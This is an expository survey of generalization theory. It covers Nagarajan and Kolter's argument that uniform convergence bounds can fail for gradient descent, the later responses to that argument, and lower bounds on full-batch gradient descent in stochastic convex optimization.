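A bound that explains generalization should shrink as the training set grows, but Nagarajan and Kolter found that several norm-based bounds grow instead. They then constructed examples in which gradient descent generalizes almost perfectly, yet uniform convergence in its usual form gives a nearly vacuous bound for any function class.

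### Bounds that grow with the data

They measured this in the MNIST experiment where test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$ with training set size $n$. The networks had depth 5 and 1,024 units per layer. SGD used one example at a time, with step size 0.1, and stopped once 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. Using the same stopping rule for every $n$ makes the networks comparable.

As the number of training examples $n$ increased, the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues have such quantities in the numerator and only $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, so they grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the test error by 63% and made the bounds 4.8 times as large.

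Nagarajan and Kolter tried some obvious ways to fix the bounds. They measured distance from the centre of the region that SGD reaches instead of from the initialization. This doesn't help, because networks that start from the same weights and train on two independent datasets also end up further apart as $n$ grows. They also replaced the margin of 10 with the median training margin, but the bounds then grew as $n^{0.48}$ and counted half of the training set as errors.

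The growth depends on the batch size and the depth:

| Network | Bounds with 10 times the data | Test error with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batch size 1 | × 4.8 | × 0.37 |
| Depth 5, batch size 32 | × 0.59 | × 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units, batch size 1 | × 0.86 | × 0.45 |

So the bounds don't always grow, but in all three settings they fail to fall as fast as the test error. With 16,384 training examples, larger batches also reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, even though test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter guess that small batches add noise to the weights, which increases the norms without hurting the predictions.

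### The smallest class a bound can use

These measurements concern particular bounds, and somebody might still find a better function class. To rule that out, Nagarajan and Kolter defined the tightest bound that uniform convergence could give for a particular algorithm and data distribution. Choose a collection $\mathcal{S}$ of datasets that has probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\mathcal{W}_{\mathcal{S}}$ contain only the weights that the algorithm outputs on those datasets. The tightest bound is then

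$$\epsilon_{\text{alg}}(n,\delta)=\inf_{\mathcal{S}}\;\sup_{S\in\mathcal{S}}\;\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}_{\mathcal{S}}}\big|R(w)-R_S(w)\big|.$$

A smaller class would leave out models that training produces. But the two suprema are separate, so the definition also tests each model on datasets it was not trained on. The collection $\mathcal{S}$ can exclude a fraction $\delta$ of datasets, but they have to be the same ones for every model.

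This suggests that we can make uniform convergence fail by finding, for each training set $S$, a second dataset $S'$ that is just as likely as $S$ and that the model trained on $S$ gets entirely wrong.

### A linear classifier that remembers noise

The simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates $x_1$ and $D$ noise coordinates $x_2$, with $D$ much larger than $n$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $32/D$ in each coordinate, so the squared length of $x_2$ is about 32.

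The weights $(w_1,w_2)$ start at zero, and the learner takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase its margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$. The gradient of that margin is $yx$, so the weights end at

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the margin of every correctly labelled input. The noise contributes a large amount only when the input's own noise vector is in the sum $w_2$:

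| Input | Signal | Noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | $+32$ | 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | $-32$ | $-28$ |

The other noise vectors in $w_2$ are nearly orthogonal to the input. Together they add a random term with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 if $D=1{,}000n$. The training error is then zero and the test error is about 0.004%.

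Let $S'$ be the training set with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the labels unchanged. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. The classifier trained on $S$ gets every example in $S'$ wrong.

It remains to show that no choice of $\mathcal{S}$ avoids the problem. Take $\delta=0.05$ and draw a random $S$. The chance that $S$ lies outside $\mathcal{S}$ is at most 5%. The same is true of $S'$, because it has the same distribution. The chance that the test error exceeds its usual small value $\epsilon$ is at most 5%, and the chance that the classifier gets any of $S'$ right is at most 3.4%. These add up to less than 19%, so more than four in five datasets avoid all four problems. For any such dataset, the trained weights $w$ are in the class and $S'$ is in $\mathcal{S}$, so

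$$\epsilon_{\text{alg}}\ge|R(w)-R_{S'}(w)|\ge1-\epsilon.$$

The theorem holds for all $\delta<1/4$ when $D$ is at least of order $n\log n$. A second theorem covers an infinitely wide network with exponential units in which only the output weights are trained. For that network, the number of noise coordinates need only be of order $\log n$.

The usual norm bound fails in the same way. The weights have norm $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have norm about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The complexity term for linear classifiers, $2Bb/(\theta\sqrt n)$, is about 1.9 for every $n$ because the $\sqrt n$ in the weight norm cancels the one in the denominator.

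Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no choice of margin $\theta$ reliably brings the training loss plus the uniform convergence term below 1/2. Letting the bound vary with the trained weights doesn't help either, if it must still be at least as large as the generalization gap on nearly every dataset.

### Two concentric spheres

In the linear example, the noise coordinates are separate from the signal, and training is a single pass. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore also tried a standard network on data without noise coordinates. The inputs lie in 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish the classes, using SGD with batches of 64. Test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grew from 4,096 to 65,536.

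For the bad dataset, they moved every training point straight out or in to the other sphere and flipped its label. Because the points are uniformly distributed on each sphere, the new dataset again has the same distribution as the training set. The network misclassified every point in it, even with about 60,000 training points. Each training point had pushed the decision boundary past its copy on the other sphere, which is only 0.1 away. Random points are much farther apart, about 1.4 on the inner sphere, and at random test points the boundary usually lay between the spheres.

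This argument against uniform convergence works only if the misclassified points correspond to the training examples and together look like an ordinary sample. Ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, would not be enough. Nagarajan explains that earlier work on the same spheres found misclassified points by perturbing test inputs in arbitrary directions.

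The result is sensitive to the setup. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved points correctly. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) proved in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* that the effect occurs for infinitely wide ReLU networks and traced it to the output bias, the constant that the last layer adds.

If that is the network's only bias, its output changes linearly along every ray from the origin, starting at $f(0)$. Suppose training makes the output $+1$ at a point on the inner sphere, which has radius 1. The output at its twin, at radius 1.1, must be negative for the twin to be classified correctly, so it must fall by more than 1 over a distance of 0.1. This requires $f(0)$ to be above 11. By the same reasoning, if the output is $-1$ at a point on the outer sphere, its twin is classified correctly only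 if $f(0)$ is above 10. If $f(0)$ is below 10, the network misclassifies every twin.

In experiments by Bachmann and colleagues, including one with a network of width 1,000, the effect disappeared when training started with a larger output bias, which raises $f(0)$. More data also raises $f(0)$. For radii 1 and 1.1, their approximation for large samples gives $f(0)=21$, enough to classify every twin correctly. They conclude that the failure comes from data in which only the distance from the origin matters, and does not carry over directly to other datasets. This makes the spheres weak evidence about photographs, but it doesn't affect the linear theorem.

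### Uniform stability fails on the linear example too

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as a promising alternative to uniform convergence. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies stability to their linear classifier, again with $D=1{,}000n$.

Replacing training example $i$ with a fresh one does not change $w_1$, because every example adds the same vector $2u$ to it. The sum $w_2$ loses $y_ix_{2,i}$ and gains the new example's noise vector.

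The noise-negated twin of example $i$ has a margin of about $4-32=-28$ when example $i$ is in the training set. Without example $i$, the $-32$ term disappears and the margin is 4, give or take 1. Replacing one example therefore turns a wrong prediction into a right one, however large $n$ is.

The ramp loss with $\theta=1$ also changes from 1 to 0, so its uniform stability constant is 1 and the bound on the gap is vacuous. The problem is therefore not specific to the 0-or-1 loss, whose stability constant can only be 0 or 1 here. This is consistent with the convex bound of Hardt and colleagues, which allows the margin to change by up to $2\times32=64$ after one pass with step size 1 on inputs of squared length 32. Here the margin changes by 32.

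On-average stability measures the change at example $i$ itself. Its margin falls from about 36 to about 4, which is still well above 1. The expected increase is only about 0.00004 for the 0-or-1 loss and about 0.0004 for the ramp loss.

By the replace-one identity, these numbers are also the expected gaps, so their small size does not explain why the gaps are small. The explanation is in the weights, where all $n$ examples contribute equally to the signal, so the other examples are enough to classify the one that was removed. What the classifier memorizes about each example is nearly orthogonal to the other inputs it is likely to receive.

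The training set here is typical, and the twin has the same distribution as any fresh example. Uniform stability still fails because its definition allows the test point to depend on the training set, as the separate suprema do in uniform convergence. Averaging over training sets would not be enough if the definition still took the worst test point. Stability at the replaced example avoids this problem.

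*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that no single classical mechanism should be expected to explain all generalization. It says a theorem is still needed to separate the cases where stability is the right explanation from those where the model generalizes well but stability can't be the reason.

### Replacing the model with a simpler one

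If memorized noise is what defeats uniform convergence, one response is to apply it to a version of the model without the noise. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model $\hat w$ with a surrogate $Q$, a simpler model that may be random. The expected gap of $\hat w$ is the expected value of

$$\underbrace{R(\hat w)-R(Q)}_{\text{change in population risk}}+\underbrace{R(Q)-R_S(Q)}_{\text{gap of the surrogate}}+\underbrace{R_S(Q)-R_S(\hat w)}_{\text{change in empirical risk}}.$$

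Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term.

They show this with a classifier for strings of bits, modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. The classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 100 bits and 10,000 examples, its test error is practically zero, while uniform convergence gives a bound of practically 1.

Their surrogate redraws the first $k$ bits of every training string at random for each prediction. It no longer makes its errors in fixed places, so it does well on the dataset of opposites. Redrawing 20 of the 100 bits gives a bound of 14 percentage points on the original classifier's expected gap, and redrawing 30 lowers the bound to 0.013 points.

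The same method works for linear regression with more features than examples, where the surrogate is the smallest-norm solution that fits the noiseless training labels.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, an obvious surrogate sets $w_2$ to zero. Since $w_1$ is the same for every dataset, the surrogate class contains a single function, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its generalization gap. We must also show that restoring $w_2$ barely changes the population risk, which takes a direct calculation about fresh noise and doesn't use uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter anticipated this surrogate and objected that a bound for the modified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original generalizes.

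Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence then explains only part of the generalization. They also note that the method can become circular. If $Q$ is the average of the classifier over all possible training sets, the surrogate class again has one member, but bounding its training error is as hard as the original problem.

It is hard to find a suitable surrogate for a real network. On the spheres, Bachmann and colleagues tried the natural candidate, the component of the infinitely wide network that contributes most to its predictions. This component classified the training and test data perfectly, but with small samples it still misclassified the twins.

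### One-sided bounds and zero training error

The model has high empirical risk on all the bad datasets, but its population risk is low. Overestimating the population risk in this way is harmless, because a practitioner only needs to know that $R(w)$ is not much larger than $R_S(w)$. The theorem, however, concerns the absolute difference between them.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that the argument cannot rule out one-sided bounds. If every model in the class has test error at most $\epsilon$, then $R(w)-R_S(w)$ is at most $\epsilon$ on every dataset. But using that class requires already knowing that its models have small test error. Existing proofs bound the two-sided difference, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make them purely one-sided.

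Zhou and colleagues studied linear regression with a few useful features and very many junk ones. The labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$. The smallest-norm predictor that exactly fits the training data has an expected squared error that approaches $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows.

A two-sided bound cannot show this. Suppose there are no useful features. A predictor trained on the same labels, but with the signs of all the junk features reversed, outputs exactly the negative of each label on the original inputs. Its empirical risk on those inputs is about $4\sigma^2$ and its population risk is about $\sigma^2$, so the difference is about $3\sigma^2$. Zhou and colleagues extend the argument to problems with useful features and to many other methods that fit the data exactly.

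They then restricted the class to predictors with zero empirical risk on the given training set, which excludes the predictor from the sign-reversed data. This is a standard form of uniform convergence for problems without label noise. In the limit they study, the largest population risk among such predictors with norm at most $\alpha$ times the minimum is exactly $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. A predictor whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a risk of at most $1.21\sigma^2$, a bound that requires both the small norm and the exact fit.

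Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a version for linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then with high probability

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le B,\;R_S(w)=0}R(w)\le(1+o(1))\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

When the variance is spread over far more than $n$ directions, a predictor of norm about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$ fits the data exactly, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector. Substituting this for $B$ gives a risk of about

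$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n}\Big)^2.$$

With $\sigma=\|w^*\|=1$, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 1.21, compared with the lowest possible risk of 1. The second term goes to zero as $n$ grows, so uniform convergence does explain why these predictors can fit noise and still predict well.

The constant in front of $B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n$ has to be 1. An earlier bound of the same form had a factor of $200{,}000\log^3n$. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the tight version should hold only for Gaussian data, but they leave open whether it holds for other distributions.

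Suppose we reverse the sign of $w_1$ in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example and keep $w_2$. The norm is still $6\sqrt n$, and the training margins are about $-4+32=28$, so the training error is still zero. But the margin on fresh examples is about $-4$, and the test error is nearly 100%. So a small norm and zero training error don't guarantee low test error in this example. A norm-based bound would have to distinguish training margins of 28 from the original margins of 36, which requires nearly exact constants.

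Koehler and colleagues discuss another impossibility result, in which Bartlett and Long proved that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Their result doesn't cover bounds that also use the training error or the noise level. A bound restricted to predictors with zero training error uses the training error, and it limits the generalization gap instead of the excess risk, so it is compatible with Bartlett and Long's result.

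### How much of the claim survives

The theorem for linear models still holds, and it shows that gradient descent can have a generalization gap close to zero on a problem where every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1, even if the class contains only the models that gradient descent finds. The same limit applies to norm-based bounds evaluated at the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result, with a smaller constant, to the standard ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into bounds for a single network.

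Uniform convergence could still explain generalization. One-sided bounds, bounds for models with zero training error, and bounds for a surrogate all remain possible, and two of these have succeeded in linear regression. Nagarajan and Kolter also exclude training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay, from their conclusion. But the random-label experiment showed that networks can generalize without explicit regularization, so a bound that needed weight decay would not explain those cases.

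For deep networks on ordinary data, they conjecture that SGD finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations, whose positions depend on the training set. The growth of the norms with $n$ and their sensitivity to batch size are consistent with this conjecture but don't prove it. A similar proof for MNIST or CIFAR-10 would need a second dataset that is as likely as the training set but that the network gets almost entirely wrong. Gaussian noise and uniform spheres have symmetries that supply such a dataset. The obvious symmetry of photographs is reflection, which is unlikely to supply one because a network that recognizes a dog usually recognizes its mirror image too.

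## Does full-batch gradient descent escape dependence on dimension?

Nobody has settled which explanation is right for deep networks on ordinary data, but theorists can prove that one can work where the other fails in a simpler problem, stochastic convex optimization (SCO). In SCO, the parameters $w$ lie in a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and every example $z$ gives a convex loss $f(w;z)$ whose slope is at most a constant $L$, usually 1. The algorithm sees $n$ examples, and its excess risk must be small whatever distribution they come from.

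When $L=1$, one pass of SGD with step size $1/\sqrt n$ has an expected excess risk of at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01. Full-batch GD's excess risk does depend on the dimension at the usual step sizes, even with the same losses and examples.

### Learning without uniform convergence

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that learnability and uniform convergence are equivalent in binary classification but not for more general losses. Vapnik already knew of trivial exceptions. For example, if one function has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example, minimizing the empirical risk always finds it, even if uniform convergence fails for the class. The failure is more serious in SCO, where minimizing the empirical risk can fail on problems that SGD learns.

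Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, describe the core of the construction. Each example is a string of $d$ random bits, and its loss is

$$f(w;z)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}z(k)\,w(k)^2.$$

Here is a possible training set with three examples and eight coordinates:

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
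| Example 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three examples have a zero at coordinate 5. If $w$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, its empirical risk is zero. But half of all future examples have a one at that coordinate, so its population risk is 1/2. The origin also has zero empirical risk, but its population risk is zero, so we can't distinguish the good minimizer from the bad one by training loss.

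A given coordinate is zero in all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so such a coordinate is likely to exist only when $d$ is around $2^n$ or more. The number of examples must therefore grow with $\log d$, a very weak dependence on dimension.

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, made it linear by replacing the coordinates with directions that are only roughly orthogonal. In $d$ dimensions there are at least $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors that are pairwise at least 60 degrees apart. Each example selects a random half $V$ of them and has the loss

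$$f(w;V)=\max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V}\langle v,w\rangle\Big\}.$$

At any one of these vectors $v$, the loss is 1 if the example selected $v$ and 1/2 if it didn't, so the population risk is 3/4. If $d$ is at least $6n$, then with probability above 1/2 there is at least one vector that no training example selected. That vector has an empirical risk of 1/2, the lowest possible, but an excess risk of 1/4. For 10,000 examples, this takes 60,000 dimensions instead of about $2^{10{,}000}$. A smooth version of the loss still has an empirical minimizer with an excess risk of 1/128.

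Feldman's bad minimizer performs better on its training data than on the population, the reverse of what happened with the bad datasets in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. A one-sided bound therefore also fails, whether it covers the whole ball or only the models with the lowest possible training loss. Uniform convergence could still hold on the smaller set of models that a particular algorithm reaches.

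Feldman also proved that uniform convergence to within $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ examples. Minimizing the empirical risk takes fewer. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that about $d/\epsilon+1/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough for every minimizer, which matches Feldman's lower bound up to logarithms. For a million dimensions and $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

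| Guarantee | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Empirical and population risk close throughout the ball | 10 billion |
| Every minimizer of the empirical risk has low excess risk | 100 million |
| One pass of SGD has low excess risk | 10,000 |

A form of stability takes the place of uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem is learnable exactly when some algorithm is stable, in a suitable sense, and comes close to minimizing the empirical risk as $n$ grows. Their theorem doesn't establish whether GD is such an algorithm.

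### What corners do to stability

The stability bound for GD on smooth convex losses, $2L^2\eta T/n$, holds in any dimension. But the general stochastic convex optimization problem allows losses with corners, where the gradient jumps. Suppose the loss is $|w|$ and two runs are at $0.001$ and $-0.001$. A gradient step of size $0.01$ moves the first to $-0.009$ and the second to $0.009$. The distance between them grows from $0.002$ to $0.018$, even though both runs used the same loss.

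Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far this can go. Let $\delta_t$ again be the distance between the two runs, and let $g$ and $g'$ be their gradients on a shared loss. After one step,

$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2-2\eta\,\langle g-g',\,w_t-w'_t\rangle+\eta^2\|g-g'\|^2.$$

For smooth losses and step sizes up to $2/\beta$, the inner product cancels the last term. Without smoothness, convexity guarantees only that the inner product isn't negative, so once the runs have separated, the last term can add as much as $4L^2\eta^2$ to the squared distance at every step. After $T$ steps, the distance can reach $2L\eta\sqrt T$.

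The example that differs adds a push of at most $2\eta L/n$ per step, as in the smooth case. With both effects included, the stability constant satisfies

$$\gamma\le4L^2\Big(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big).$$

The same bound holds for SGD that draws its examples with replacement. The first term doesn't contain $n$, so more data doesn't reduce it.

A better proof cannot remove it either. Bassily and colleagues give all but one of the examples the loss $\max\{0,w(1),\dots,w(d)\}$, and the remaining example a tiny linear loss that pushes every coordinate upward. GD stays at the origin without the linear loss, but with it the first step makes every coordinate slightly positive. The gradient of the maximum then moves the largest coordinate down to about $-\eta$, and each later step does the same to another coordinate. After $T$ steps, about $T$ coordinates are near $-\eta$, so GD is roughly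 $\eta\sqrt T$ from the origin. For 10,000 steps of size 0.01, this distance is about 1, the radius of the ball. The construction requires at least as many dimensions as steps.

This doesn't show that GD overfits, because all the points GD reaches here have nearly the same low population risk. SGD is unstable on the same losses, but one-pass SGD still learns with its standard step size because every step uses a fresh example.

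### The price of a guarantee with 10,000 examples

To bound the excess risk, add the training error that remains after $T$ steps to the stability bound. With $L=1$,

$$\text{expected excess risk}\le4\eta\sqrt T+\frac{4\eta T}{n}+\frac{1}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

When $n=10{,}000$ and GD runs for 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the natural choice for minimizing the training loss, the first term alone is 4, so the bound is vacuous. If the losses were $\beta$-smooth with $\beta \le 200$, the stability bound for the same run would be 0.02.

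Smaller steps reduce the first term, but then GD needs more of them to fit the data. With a step size of $10^{-6}$ and $10^8$ steps, each of the first two terms is 0.04 and the total is 0.085, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$ but with a large constant. Choosing the best constant step size for each number of steps gives:

| Full-batch steps | Best step size | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $3.5\times10^{-4}$ | 0.28 |
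| $10^6$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.094 |
| $10^8$ | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.040 |

Each full-batch step uses all 10,000 examples, so the run in the last row takes $10^{12}$ gradient evaluations. One pass of SGD takes 10,000 evaluations and has a better guarantee.

Varying the step size during training can't lower the order of the number of steps $T$ required. The training error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ only if the step sizes sum to at least order $\sqrt n$, and the stability term is that small only if their squares sum to at most order $1/n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, both conditions can hold only if $T$ is at least of order $n^2$.

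So GD can avoid dependence on dimension, but this proof shows it only for tiny steps and very long training. The stability bound might also overestimate the actual risk, as it does for one-pass SGD.

### Steering gradient descent to a bad minimizer

Amir, Koren and Livni showed that pessimism about GD is justified. Their construction combines the bad coordinates used by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with the instability shown by Bassily and colleagues. Feldman's bad minimizers were not enough, because GD started at the origin is already at a good minimizer and stays there.

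In a simplified version of their construction, each example adds a tiny linear term to its loss. This term pushes $w(k)$ slightly up if $z(k)=0$, and down $n$ times as hard if $z(k)=1$. The average of these terms over the training set pushes a coordinate up only if every example has a zero there. In the table of bits, coordinate 4 moves down because one example has a one there, and only coordinate 5 moves up. The maximum term then pushes coordinate 5 to about $-\eta$. No training example puts weight on that coordinate, so nothing pulls it back. With enough dimensions there are $T$ such coordinates, and GD moves all of them.

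In this version, the population risk rises by $\eta^2T/2$. The full construction takes the square root of the sum of squares in the loss and obtains a lower bound on the excess risk of order

$$\eta\sqrt T+\frac{1}{\eta T}.$$

The best step size for $T$ steps is $T^{-3/4}$, which leaves an excess risk of order $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, the excess risk is then at least 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and reaching 0.01 takes $10^8$ steps. At the standard step size of $1/\sqrt T$, the excess risk can be at least 1/48 for losses with slope up to 3, regardless of the number of examples $n$, but the proof requires at least $32T\cdot2^n$ dimensions.

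*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extends the lower bound from plain GD, which practitioners rarely use, to every method that uses the data only through the value and gradient of the average loss. This includes methods with momentum, adaptive step sizes, and penalties or noise that don't depend on the data. Any such method needs at least order $n^2$ steps to reach an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ in every dimension. Those steps require order $n^3$ gradients of individual examples, compared with order $n$ for SGD.

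The stability guarantee for regularized learning applies to the exact minimizer, so the result for penalties does not contradict it. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.02$, a point whose regularized training loss is within 0.01 of the minimum can still be at distance 1 from the minimizer. A full-batch method can get within 0.01 of the minimum loss long before it gets close to the minimizer.

Tiny steps don't work by acting as a hidden penalty either. *Never Go Full Batch* cites a result by Dauber and colleagues showing that, for any penalty, there are convex problems on which gradient descent doesn't converge to the penalized solution.

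### From $\log d$ to $d$ examples

These lower bounds used a dimension $d$ exponential in the number of examples, so they left open whether GD at standard step sizes could learn from, for example, $(\log d)^2$ examples. To rule this out, theorists had to steer GD towards one of Feldman's roughly orthogonal directions. These directions overlap, so a step along one disturbs progress along another.

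*The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) avoids the interference by placing many copies of Feldman's construction in separate subspaces, so that GD takes only one step in each. GD must also move in a bad direction that depends on the whole training set, although the gradient of each example's loss depends only on that example and the current parameters. The paper therefore designs losses that make GD encode the training set in the parameters during its early steps. Later gradients depend on this encoding and move GD toward the bad minimizer. The construction works in order $n^2$ dimensions, so GD needs at least order $\sqrt d$ examples.

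Their losses are differentiable everywhere, so the result doesn't depend on which subgradient GD uses at a non-differentiable point. The result is still consistent with the stability theorem for smooth losses, because the gradients change too quickly for that theorem to apply at these step sizes.

Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, then reached a linear dependence. For $T$ up to order $d^3$, the excess risk is at least of order

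$$\min\Big\{\frac dn,\,1\Big\}\cdot\min\big\{\eta\sqrt T,\,1\big\}.$$

At the standard step size, the second factor is 1. Combined with the upper bound of Carmon and colleagues, this gives an excess risk of order $d/n+1/\sqrt n$ for up to order $n^{1.5}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. So on the hardest problems, GD at standard step sizes is no better than the worst minimizer of the empirical risk.

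The result concerns the rate and gives little information about actual error. Even when $d$ is more than a thousand times $n$, Livni's constants give a lower bound on excess risk of only about 0.000007, for losses with slope up to 4. This bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so it rules out learning at a rate that is independent of dimension.

### When every near-minimizer overfits

In Feldman's construction some minimizers are good, and a typical solution might be one of them. Feldman asked whether the only minimizer could be bad when $d$ is proportional to $n$. Burla and Livni (2026) answered yes in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They constructed a problem in $6n$ dimensions with a single minimizer. With probability at least 1/2, every point whose empirical risk is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant. For 10,000 examples,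 this tolerance is of order $10^{-6}$.

The construction splits the parameters into two parts. A linear term moves one part towards a record of which examples are in the training set. A convex term links this record to the other part and lowers the loss slightly if that part points in Feldman's bad direction for those examples, which is enough to make the bad direction the unique minimum. The loss is strongly convex with $\lambda=n^{-3/2}$, so the earlier stability bound, $2L^2/(\lambda n)$, is $2\sqrt n$, which is vacuous.

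Every convex problem still has a good solution whose training loss is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the minimum, because regularized learning finds one. It is unknown whether every solution can be bad when the training loss must be within some precision between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$ of the minimum.

| Source | What can overfit | Order of $d$ required |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Some minimizers | $2^n$ |
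| Feldman | Some minimizers | $n$ |
| Amir and colleagues | GD at standard step sizes | $T\cdot2^n$ |
| Schliserman and colleagues | GD at standard step sizes | $n^2$ |
| Livni | GD at standard step sizes | $n$ |
| Burla and Livni | Every near-minimizer | $n$ |

Burla and Livni's result also limits how long GD can safely train with tiny steps. The upper bound contains the term $\eta T/n$, which grows with training time, but the $\eta\sqrt T$ lower bounds leave open the possibility that long training does no harm if the steps are small enough. The earlier proof that it eventually does harm applied only once $\eta T$ exceeded about $4^n$. Burla and Livni prove that, for $\eta T$ above $\sqrt n$, the excess risk can be at least of order

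$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{1.5}}},\,1\right\}.$$

With 10,000 examples, steps small enough to make $\eta\sqrt T$ negligible, and constants ignored, the bounds compare as follows:

| $\eta T$ | Lower bound | Upper bound, $\eta T/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | vacuous |

The bounds agree at $\eta T=\sqrt n$, where GD also reaches its best guarantee. They differ most at $\eta T=n$, where the upper bound is already vacuous but the lower bound, $n^{-1/4}$, still goes to zero as $n$ grows. For $\eta T$ between $n$ and $n^{1.5}$, GD might be unstable and still learn in any dimension, but nobody has proved this or ruled it out.

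Zhang, Teng and Zhang's lower bound of $\eta T/n$ for smooth losses doesn't settle the question, because SCO confines the parameters to a ball. Burla and Livni point out that unconstrained GD can have a gap of order $\eta T/n$ even with one parameter, but that it overfits in that case only once the parameter has grown to order $\sqrt n$. At that size the losses can be arbitrarily large, and no algorithm could be expected to learn. Burla and Livni's own lower bounds use nonsmooth losses, so the effect of training beyond $\eta T=n$ is also open for smooth losses inside a ball.

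### Worst cases and real networks

The loss of a ReLU network isn't convex, and it has corners because the network's output bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The favourable GD bound for smooth convex losses therefore doesn't cover these networks. The Inception network in the random-label experiment had about 33 parameters per training image, so a guarantee that requires examples in proportion to $d$ would be useless for it. If stability explains why such a network generalizes, the argument has to use something about the data or the architecture that SCO leaves out.

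Linear classifiers show how much the extra structure can matter. The hinge loss is zero once an example's margin reaches 1 and rises linearly below that, so it has a corner. For 10,000 steps of size 0.01 on 10,000 examples, the stability bound is again about 4. But if inputs and weights have length at most 1, the Rademacher argument bounds the expected gap by $2/\sqrt n=0.02$ in any dimension and for any optimizer, so uniform convergence gives the useful guarantee here. As Amir, Koren and Livni note, learning in linear models and regression follows from uniform convergence, and SCO is one of the few settings where the choice of algorithm provably matters without special assumptions about the data.

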